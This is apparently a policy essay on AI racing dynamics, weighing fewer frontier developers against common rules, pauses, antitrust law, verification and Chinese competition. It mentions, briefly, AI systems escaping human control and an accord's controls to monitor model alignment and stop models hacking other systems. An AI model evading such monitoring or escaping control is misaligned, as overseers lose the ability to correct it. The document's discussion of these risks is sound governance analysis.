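In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its general availability an "adaptation buffer". She accepts that malicious people with very capable AI could do enormous damage. But she thinks a policy of keeping such AI from them indefinitely would fail, and would require increasingly intrusive surveillance as it failed.

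Toner argues that training the best model in the world gets more expensive every year, but matching any fixed level of ability quickly gets cheaper. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less uranium each year, until inspectors had to watch everyone who owned a large enough plot of soil. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip match a given frontier model within a year.

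If she's right, having fewer frontier developers can delay the spread of a capability but can't prevent it. A hacking ability that only two companies can build today may be within reach of fifty organisations in a few years, most of them not frontier developers. Limiting that number would require restricting ordinary computing as well as the companies at the frontier.

A delay is useful only if people prepare during it. Toner's suggestions include training the operators of power grids and similar systems, building better defensive software, and planning how to recover from large attacks. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) similarly treats adaptation as a necessary complement to restrictions on AI itself. Project Glasswing, probably the best example so far, used the delay to find flaws, but each flaw still needed a repair, which users then had to install.

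Five months may be enough to repair a widely used program, but it is far too short for most of the defenses Toner suggests against biological attacks, such as developing broad vaccines, stockpiling protective equipment and expanding disease monitoring. AISI's lag estimates cover only hacking, and the institute warns against applying them to other capabilities. If open-weight models gained dangerous biological skills after a similar lag, governments would have to start preparing long before the first model had them. This is why Toner wants better forecasts as well as modest delays.

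She also admits that the strategy could fail if several threats arrive at once, or if someone suddenly makes an already public model much more dangerous. GLM-5.3's improvement on GLM-5.2 in two months, without a new base model, is a mild example of the second. She does not claim that the approach would work against AI systems that escape human control.

### The number of developers or the least careful one

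Suppose a developer first has a capability at time *t* and keeps it contained for a further time *h*. The capability becomes available to everyone at the smallest value of

t + h

among all developers. For Anthropic and OpenAI, *t* was small in the case of Mythos Preview, but neither published its weights, so *h* was long. For Z.ai, *t* was a little over four months and *h* about two weeks. If GLM-5.3 is a fair match for Mythos Preview, Z.ai therefore set the date, at nearly five months. Another careful company at the frontier would not have changed it, unless Z.ai had learned something from that company's models or staff.

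The yearly risk of a leak also depends on which developers remain, if some are more careful than others. If four developers each have a 1 per cent chance of a leak in a year and a fifth has a 20 per cent chance, the chance of at least one leak is again about 23 per cent. Removing one of the careful developers reduces it only to 22 per cent, while removing the careless one reduces it to 4 per cent.

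The least careful developer able to build a dangerous capability determines how soon it spreads. The number of developers matters mainly because the least careful of six is likely to be less careful than the least careful of two. The number also affects how much the spread is delayed if that developer becomes more cautious. An extra six-month wait by Z.ai would have kept the capability contained for that long only if no other open-weight developer had caught up.

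Merging the American companies would have done little to stop Z.ai from releasing GLM-5.3. It would have left fewer places to steal weights from and fewer models to distil, but Z.ai would still have had its own base model and its own reasons to publish.

A government deciding whether to help a struggling fourth or fifth company therefore has strong reason to consider what the company plans to do with its weights. A company that can't match the leaders' quality may publish its model to attract users, and government-provided chips would help it make a more dangerous one. In return for the chips, the government could require proper security and a period in which only defenders have access. If the government refuses to help, it loses that influence, and the company may publish whatever it already has.

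## Whether common rules can slow many developers without reducing their number

A common rule is a limit on development speed or a safety duty that binds every frontier developer, whereas conditions attached to subsidised chips bind only the companies that accept them. If such a rule worked, a country could keep five or six developers to check and compete with one another and still avoid most of the racing.

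### Slowing down alone and slowing down together

In Gan's model of the takeoff period, three racing developers each spend half their computing power on making their models more capable. A company that slows down alone falls behind in the race for market leadership. If all three slow down equally, their odds of winning stay the same, and the danger falls at every company instead of one. The only remaining drawback is a longer wait for the rewards, so the threshold for justifying another month of delay drops from 8.3 per cent to 0.25 per cent.

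With a hurdle that low, the three companies would get the best joint result by cutting capability research to 0.06 per cent of their computing power, which is close to a pause. The takeoff period would then last 69 months instead of 18, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 6 per cent.

If only one company slows to that pace, the other two slow from 50 per cent to 35, because each now has better odds of winning the prize and so has more to lose in a catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent. That drop is only 27 per cent of the reduction that a rule binding all three would bring.

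| Change from three developers racing | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| None | 75% |
| One developer slows to the coordinated pace | 57% |
| All three spend 25% of their computing power on safety, with no limit on speed | 54% |
| Two developers instead of three | 53% |
| All three slow down together, by at most a year | 47% |
| All three slow down together for as long as suits them jointly | 6% |

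The claim that rules matter more than the number of developers holds easily for the last row. A rule that delays everyone by at most a year does only slightly better than removing one developer, and governments would probably struggle to agree on even a year. When Gan starts from a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe instead of 75 per cent, the full common rule lowers it to about 4 per cent.

In the main version of Gan's model, the number of developers hardly affects the result under a common rule, because the companies' shares of the danger always add up to the same total. If each developer instead added a fixed amount of danger, five developers keeping to the pace chosen for three would face a risk of just under 10 per cent, still far below the risk with two developers racing.

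The number of developers, N, matters more when one company acts alone. If that company slows down slightly, its rivals also slow down if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times what each company keeps whether or not it wins. If the prize is worth less than that, they speed up. This multiple is 0 with two developers, 3 with three and 8 with four, and in Gan's baseline the prize is worth 3 times what each company keeps. So a lone rival would slow down, two rivals would not react to a small change, and three would speed up if they had spare computing power.

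### More safety work without a speed limit

A government might require more safety research and let developers set their own pace. In Gan's model, this improves safety, but developers cancel part of the improvement by going faster. They speed up because another month of delay removes less danger when their models are safer, while the prize is worth as much as before.

When the share of computing power used for safety rises from 5 to 10 per cent, the three developers respond by increasing the share used for capability research from 50 to 59 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 68 per cent. When the safety share is 25 per cent, they put all their remaining computing power into capability research. If they also kept to a common pace, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 4 per cent.

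Better safety research has a similar effect. If the companies learned a quarter more from each month of it, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 63 per cent if they kept to their old speed, but they speed up, so it falls only to 66 per cent. In the cases Gan tried, faster racing cancelled between a quarter and a third of the gain.

A safety duty can also limit speed indirectly. The AI Futures Project's scenario, from which Gan takes several figures, includes a regime in which outside assessors estimate the risk from each company and the government caps it. A company that can't get below the cap has to wait, however much it has spent on safety, so the cap acts more like a speed limit than a required amount of safety research does. It depends, though, on assessors' ability to estimate the risk. The project's forecasters judged that this regime would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75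 to about 40 per cent.

### Publishing every finding

Gan's model has one way to end the race without limiting developers' speed, which is for all of them to publish their capability research immediately. They would all work from the same knowledge, so none could get ahead. A developer that did more research would advance its rivals as much as itself and increase the danger from all of them. Each developer would therefore have the same reasons to slow down as the industry as a whole, and they would settle at the coordinated pace.

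Gan gives three reasons why real publication would fall short of this. A company that publishes after six months has a six-month head start. A company that keeps some of its research private has a reason to hurry with that part. And foreign developers can read the published findings without publishing their own.

If companies published all their findings, criminals could read them too, which would leave defenders less time to prepare for a dangerous capability. Publishing only safety findings would avoid most of this problem and make the companies' models safer, but it would not change the competition between the companies.

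### What the White House accord requires

The closest thing to a common rule in the United States is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives from six companies signed on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. They include every American company with a reasonable claim to be at the frontier.

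The accord asks each company that trains and deploys frontier models to set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they are aligned, both in training and in use. They should also keep models from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
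4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and oversees the repairs.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord is voluntary and has no penalties, though it states that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

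The accord does not limit how fast the companies develop their models, so Gan expects it to leave the race unchanged even if Congress made all four layers compulsory. The accord could still lower the risk by improving the companies' safety work, within the limits described above.

Gan's model doesn't cover how well audits work, so it may miss some of the accord's value. An auditor who already sees models during training would be well placed to check a speed limit if the companies ever agreed to one. And an audit that finds a serious fault may delay a model, at least if the company's board acts on it.

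### A cautious newcomer

The policy results of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues complicate the argument for having fewer developers. In their model, consolidation can help, but so can a credible promise of caution or a careful public developer, and each helps only in some circumstances.

According to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, if one company can convince its competitors that it will invest more in safety and move more slowly, they should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. This is more hopeful than Gan's result, where rivals slow only partly and sometimes not at all. The promise has to be hard for the company to drop. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause, which will have made any similar promise harder to believe.

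A public project that puts safety ahead of speed adds a developer, but it can still lower the risk because it might build AGI first and because it encourages the private companies to be more cautious.

In a made-up example, one of two private companies is certain to build AGI first, with a 30 per cent chance of catastrophe. A public project then joins them, with a 20 per cent chance of finishing first and a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe if it does. The overall risk falls to 25 per cent if the private companies don't change their behaviour. If the project's arrival made them more careless, it would still reduce the overall risk as long as the chance of catastrophe if one of them finished first stayed below about 36 per cent.

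The project can lower the risk much only if it has a real chance of finishing first. If it is so careful that it finishes first only one time in fifty, the risk falls by just half a percentage point, to 29.5 per cent. Other countries might also see a fast state project as the start of a military race.

A government that helps a struggling fourth or fifth company could try to make it put safety first as a condition of receiving chips and contracts. This would be difficult if the company still had private investors hoping for a market leader's profits. A publicly owned project could give up those profits more easily.

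### Why competition law gets in the way

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids agreements between companies that restrain trade. Courts judge most such agreements under the rule of reason, weighing their benefits against their harms. They condemn a few kinds without hearing any justification, including agreements between competitors to limit output. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a coordinated pause could fall into this second group, because the companies would be agreeing not to develop and release products.

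Felstead's earlier paper, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, also covers milder forms of cooperation, such as testing one another's models, reporting incidents, pooling computing power for safety work and setting technical standards. It argues that fear of an antitrust case may deter companies even from clearly useful cooperation.

The legal risk of a pause depends on its design. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett propose a scheme in which a developer pauses work on any model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and the other developers pause work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. Felstead compares three versions.

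| How the pause works | Legal risk | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement | Small, because the others may carry on |
| Each company signs a contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses | Intermediate, because one company's failure still stops another's work | Larger |
| The companies sign an agreement with one another | High | Probably the largest, if they keep to it |

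The features that make a pause effective, such as notification, verification and penalties for cheating, also prove that the companies made an agreement.

Arguing that the pause is for safety may not help in an antitrust case. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by claiming that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI companies, since most of the people at risk are not their customers, but doubts that a company's lawyers would want to spend years in court to find out. Plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses, and state attorneys general can sue even if the federal government does not.

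On 12 September 2026, Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI publicly agreed the same day. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that four subscribers filed the first lawsuit the following Friday, on behalf of all paying customers. They argue that slower progress makes their subscriptions worth less, and cite the July employees' statement as an early sign of coordination. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption.

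Gan's model is a partial answer to the claim about subscriptions. Under the common rule, the share of computing power left for customers rises from 45 per cent to about 95 per cent, so customers would get much more use of existing models but wait longer for better ones. Gan's model doesn't include prices or demand, so Gan doesn't conclude that customers would gain overall.

Even the accord's meetings could raise antitrust concerns. Gan cites a comment by the law firm Crowell & Moring that regular meetings to set standards may do so. American law judges some joint research and standard-setting under the more lenient rule of reason, and Gan thinks regulators should distinguish agreements about the pace of research from agreements about prices.

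### Exemptions, guidance and legislation

Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver" covering certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that the companies did not need to wait for a waiver before starting work. The request met strong resistance in Washington.

- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption. He was giving his personal opinion, according to Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.
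- Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption.
- By October the companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption, and the administration dismissed the idea as "moat-digging", as Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports.
- Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request "a ruse" and proposed another structure for the safety talks.

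Bueno de Mesquita offers a different explanation of why companies ask for rules. In some circumstances, a rule that binds everyone relieves each company of the pressure to neglect safety, so a company can sincerely want one out of self-interest. But a company that wanted to keep out newcomers might make the same request.

A rule's design is a better guide to its likely effect than the motive behind it. A costly licence for anyone who wants to train a large model protects the leaders. A speed limit that applies only at the frontier slows the leaders and lets others catch up, so it would tend to increase the number of close competitors, and the race could be fiercer if the limit later ended. Anthropic raised a similar concern in June, warning that a slowdown that let the least cautious developers catch up could leave everyone less safe.

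Many lawyers seem to favour something between an antitrust exemption and leaving the law alone. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts about agreements to slow AI. Most of those it quotes opposed an exemption, but many wanted official guidance, such as letters in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it would challenge a particular plan. One pointed out that industries have long used safety as cover for standards that harm competition. Evan Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law already leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate over an exemption suggests.

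Guidance may be enough for joint testing, but a letter from the Justice Department would not stop customers or states from suing over a pause. Felstead considers legislation the cleanest remedy but the least likely in the near term. If a law required developers to stop when their models reached certain capabilities, a company that stopped would be obeying the law rather than conspiring with its rivals.

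### Catching a company that cheats

Even a lawful pause would fail if companies could break it secretly. Obeying a common rule leaves companies' relative positions unchanged, so each could still improve its odds of winning the prize by secretly moving ahead. Gan also cites Fudenberg and Koh's finding that hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain.

In a June 2026 essay raising the idea of a pause, Anthropic said it would expect to slow down or stop if other developers near the frontier did so in a way it could verify. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the company wanted assurance that nobody could use the slowdown to "jump ahead in secret". The companies would also have to agree on what triggers a pause, what ends it and who decides.

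Inspectors could probably detect a new data centre or a very large training run. A rule like the one in Gan's model, which lets companies run as many chips as they like but not use them for capability research, would be much harder to enforce because the same chips can serve customers or train models. As AI agents do more of the research, a company's secret project might look to an inspector like heavy use by a customer.

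*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which verification slows the race during development but makes the final "breakout" stage less stable. One possible reason is that a company would learn from inspections that it was about to lose while it still had time to do something reckless. The same paper argues that well-designed legal liability can deter companies from releasing unsafe AGI. Liability has the advantage of applying to every company without any agreement between them.

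### Whether agreement gets harder with more developers

The events of September suggest that the number of companies isn't the main obstacle to a statement of intent. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Each company mainly wanted to know that the others would slow down, so once one had endorsed a slower pace, it was easier for the rest to follow. The accord had six signatories two weeks later, although it required much less of them.

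An agreement is harder to keep when it has more members. On Gan's figures, a company that secretly got six months ahead would multiply its odds against each rival by about 1.6. Its chance of winning the prize would rise from 50 to 61 per cent with one rival, and from 17 to 24 per cent with five. These are relative gains of 22 and 43 per cent. A member of a larger group is therefore more tempted to cheat, and presumably has more reason to fear that another member already has.

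Inspection also becomes more complicated as the number of companies grows. Two companies that check each other have one relationship to manage, but six have fifteen. A shared auditor reduces this to six, one for each company. Felstead thinks companies could also defend this arrangement more easily in court than a direct agreement.

Larger groups are also likely to have more varied interests. The leader may be content with a rule that freezes everyone's position, while a company in fifth place will want time to catch up first. Any agreement also has to deal with newcomers. If the existing developers had slowed down before Amazon released its model in December, Amazon could have gained on all of them without breaking a promise.

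A law avoids much of this, because it binds companies that didn't agree to it and companies that don't exist yet. Within one country, going from three developers to six would raise inspection costs but wouldn't necessarily make the rule much weaker. The number of governments involved is a more serious problem.

### Developers in China

An American law would not bind Chinese developers, and Anthropic says a meaningful pause would have to include developers in several countries. In early October 2026, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety despite progress at a summit with President Xi (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026).

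The size of the American lead limits how long the United States could delay the frontier alone. Suppose Chinese developers are seven months behind and keep their usual pace. If the American companies stop completely, the Chinese developers catch up in seven months. If the American companies go at half speed, the Chinese developers catch up in fourteen months, during which the American companies make seven months' progress. Either way, the rule delays the frontier by seven months before the American companies have to choose between racing again and losing the lead.

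Common rules for American developers would gain more time if Chinese progress depends partly on copying American models, since slowing the leader would then also slow its followers. Limits on China's supply of chips would have a similar effect. But Chinese competition would also limit the time gained by merging American companies, so it is a reason to expect less from any domestic policy rather than to prefer fewer developers.

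### Mergers and promises to help a rival

A merger has some practical advantages over a common rule. The merged company can set its own pace without an agreement with a competitor, and nobody has to check that each half is complying. Competition law could prohibit two companies from agreeing to slow down but allow them to do so after merging, if regulators approve the merger.

The disadvantages of a merger last longer than those of a common rule. If a common rule fails or turns out to be unnecessary, the government can drop it and still have all the developers, whereas a merged company is hard to split up. The remaining companies also continue to race after a merger. And a merger gives up the benefits of a second opinion and an alternative supplier, which a common rule preserves.

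The Trump administration has at times treated the number of developers as a strength. In March 2026, Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, said the country was "blessed to have at least five frontier AI labs", according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026). He was arguing that antitrust enforcers should be slow to intervene. Such restraint might make both mergers and cooperation easier.

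OpenAI's Charter, as Felstead's earlier paper quoted it in 2025, promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". This would work partly like a merger, because the number of serious competitors would fall at the most dangerous moment and the leader would have less reason to hurry. A company doesn't break antitrust law by deciding on its own to stop competing, but assisting the other project would probably require an agreement.

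The promise leaves OpenAI to judge whether the other project is safe enough and close enough. That judgement is difficult when several companies are nearly level, as they were in November 2026.

The promise would also achieve less when there are many developers. In Gan's model, one developer's withdrawal greatly lowers the risk if there are three developers to begin with, but makes no difference if there are five.
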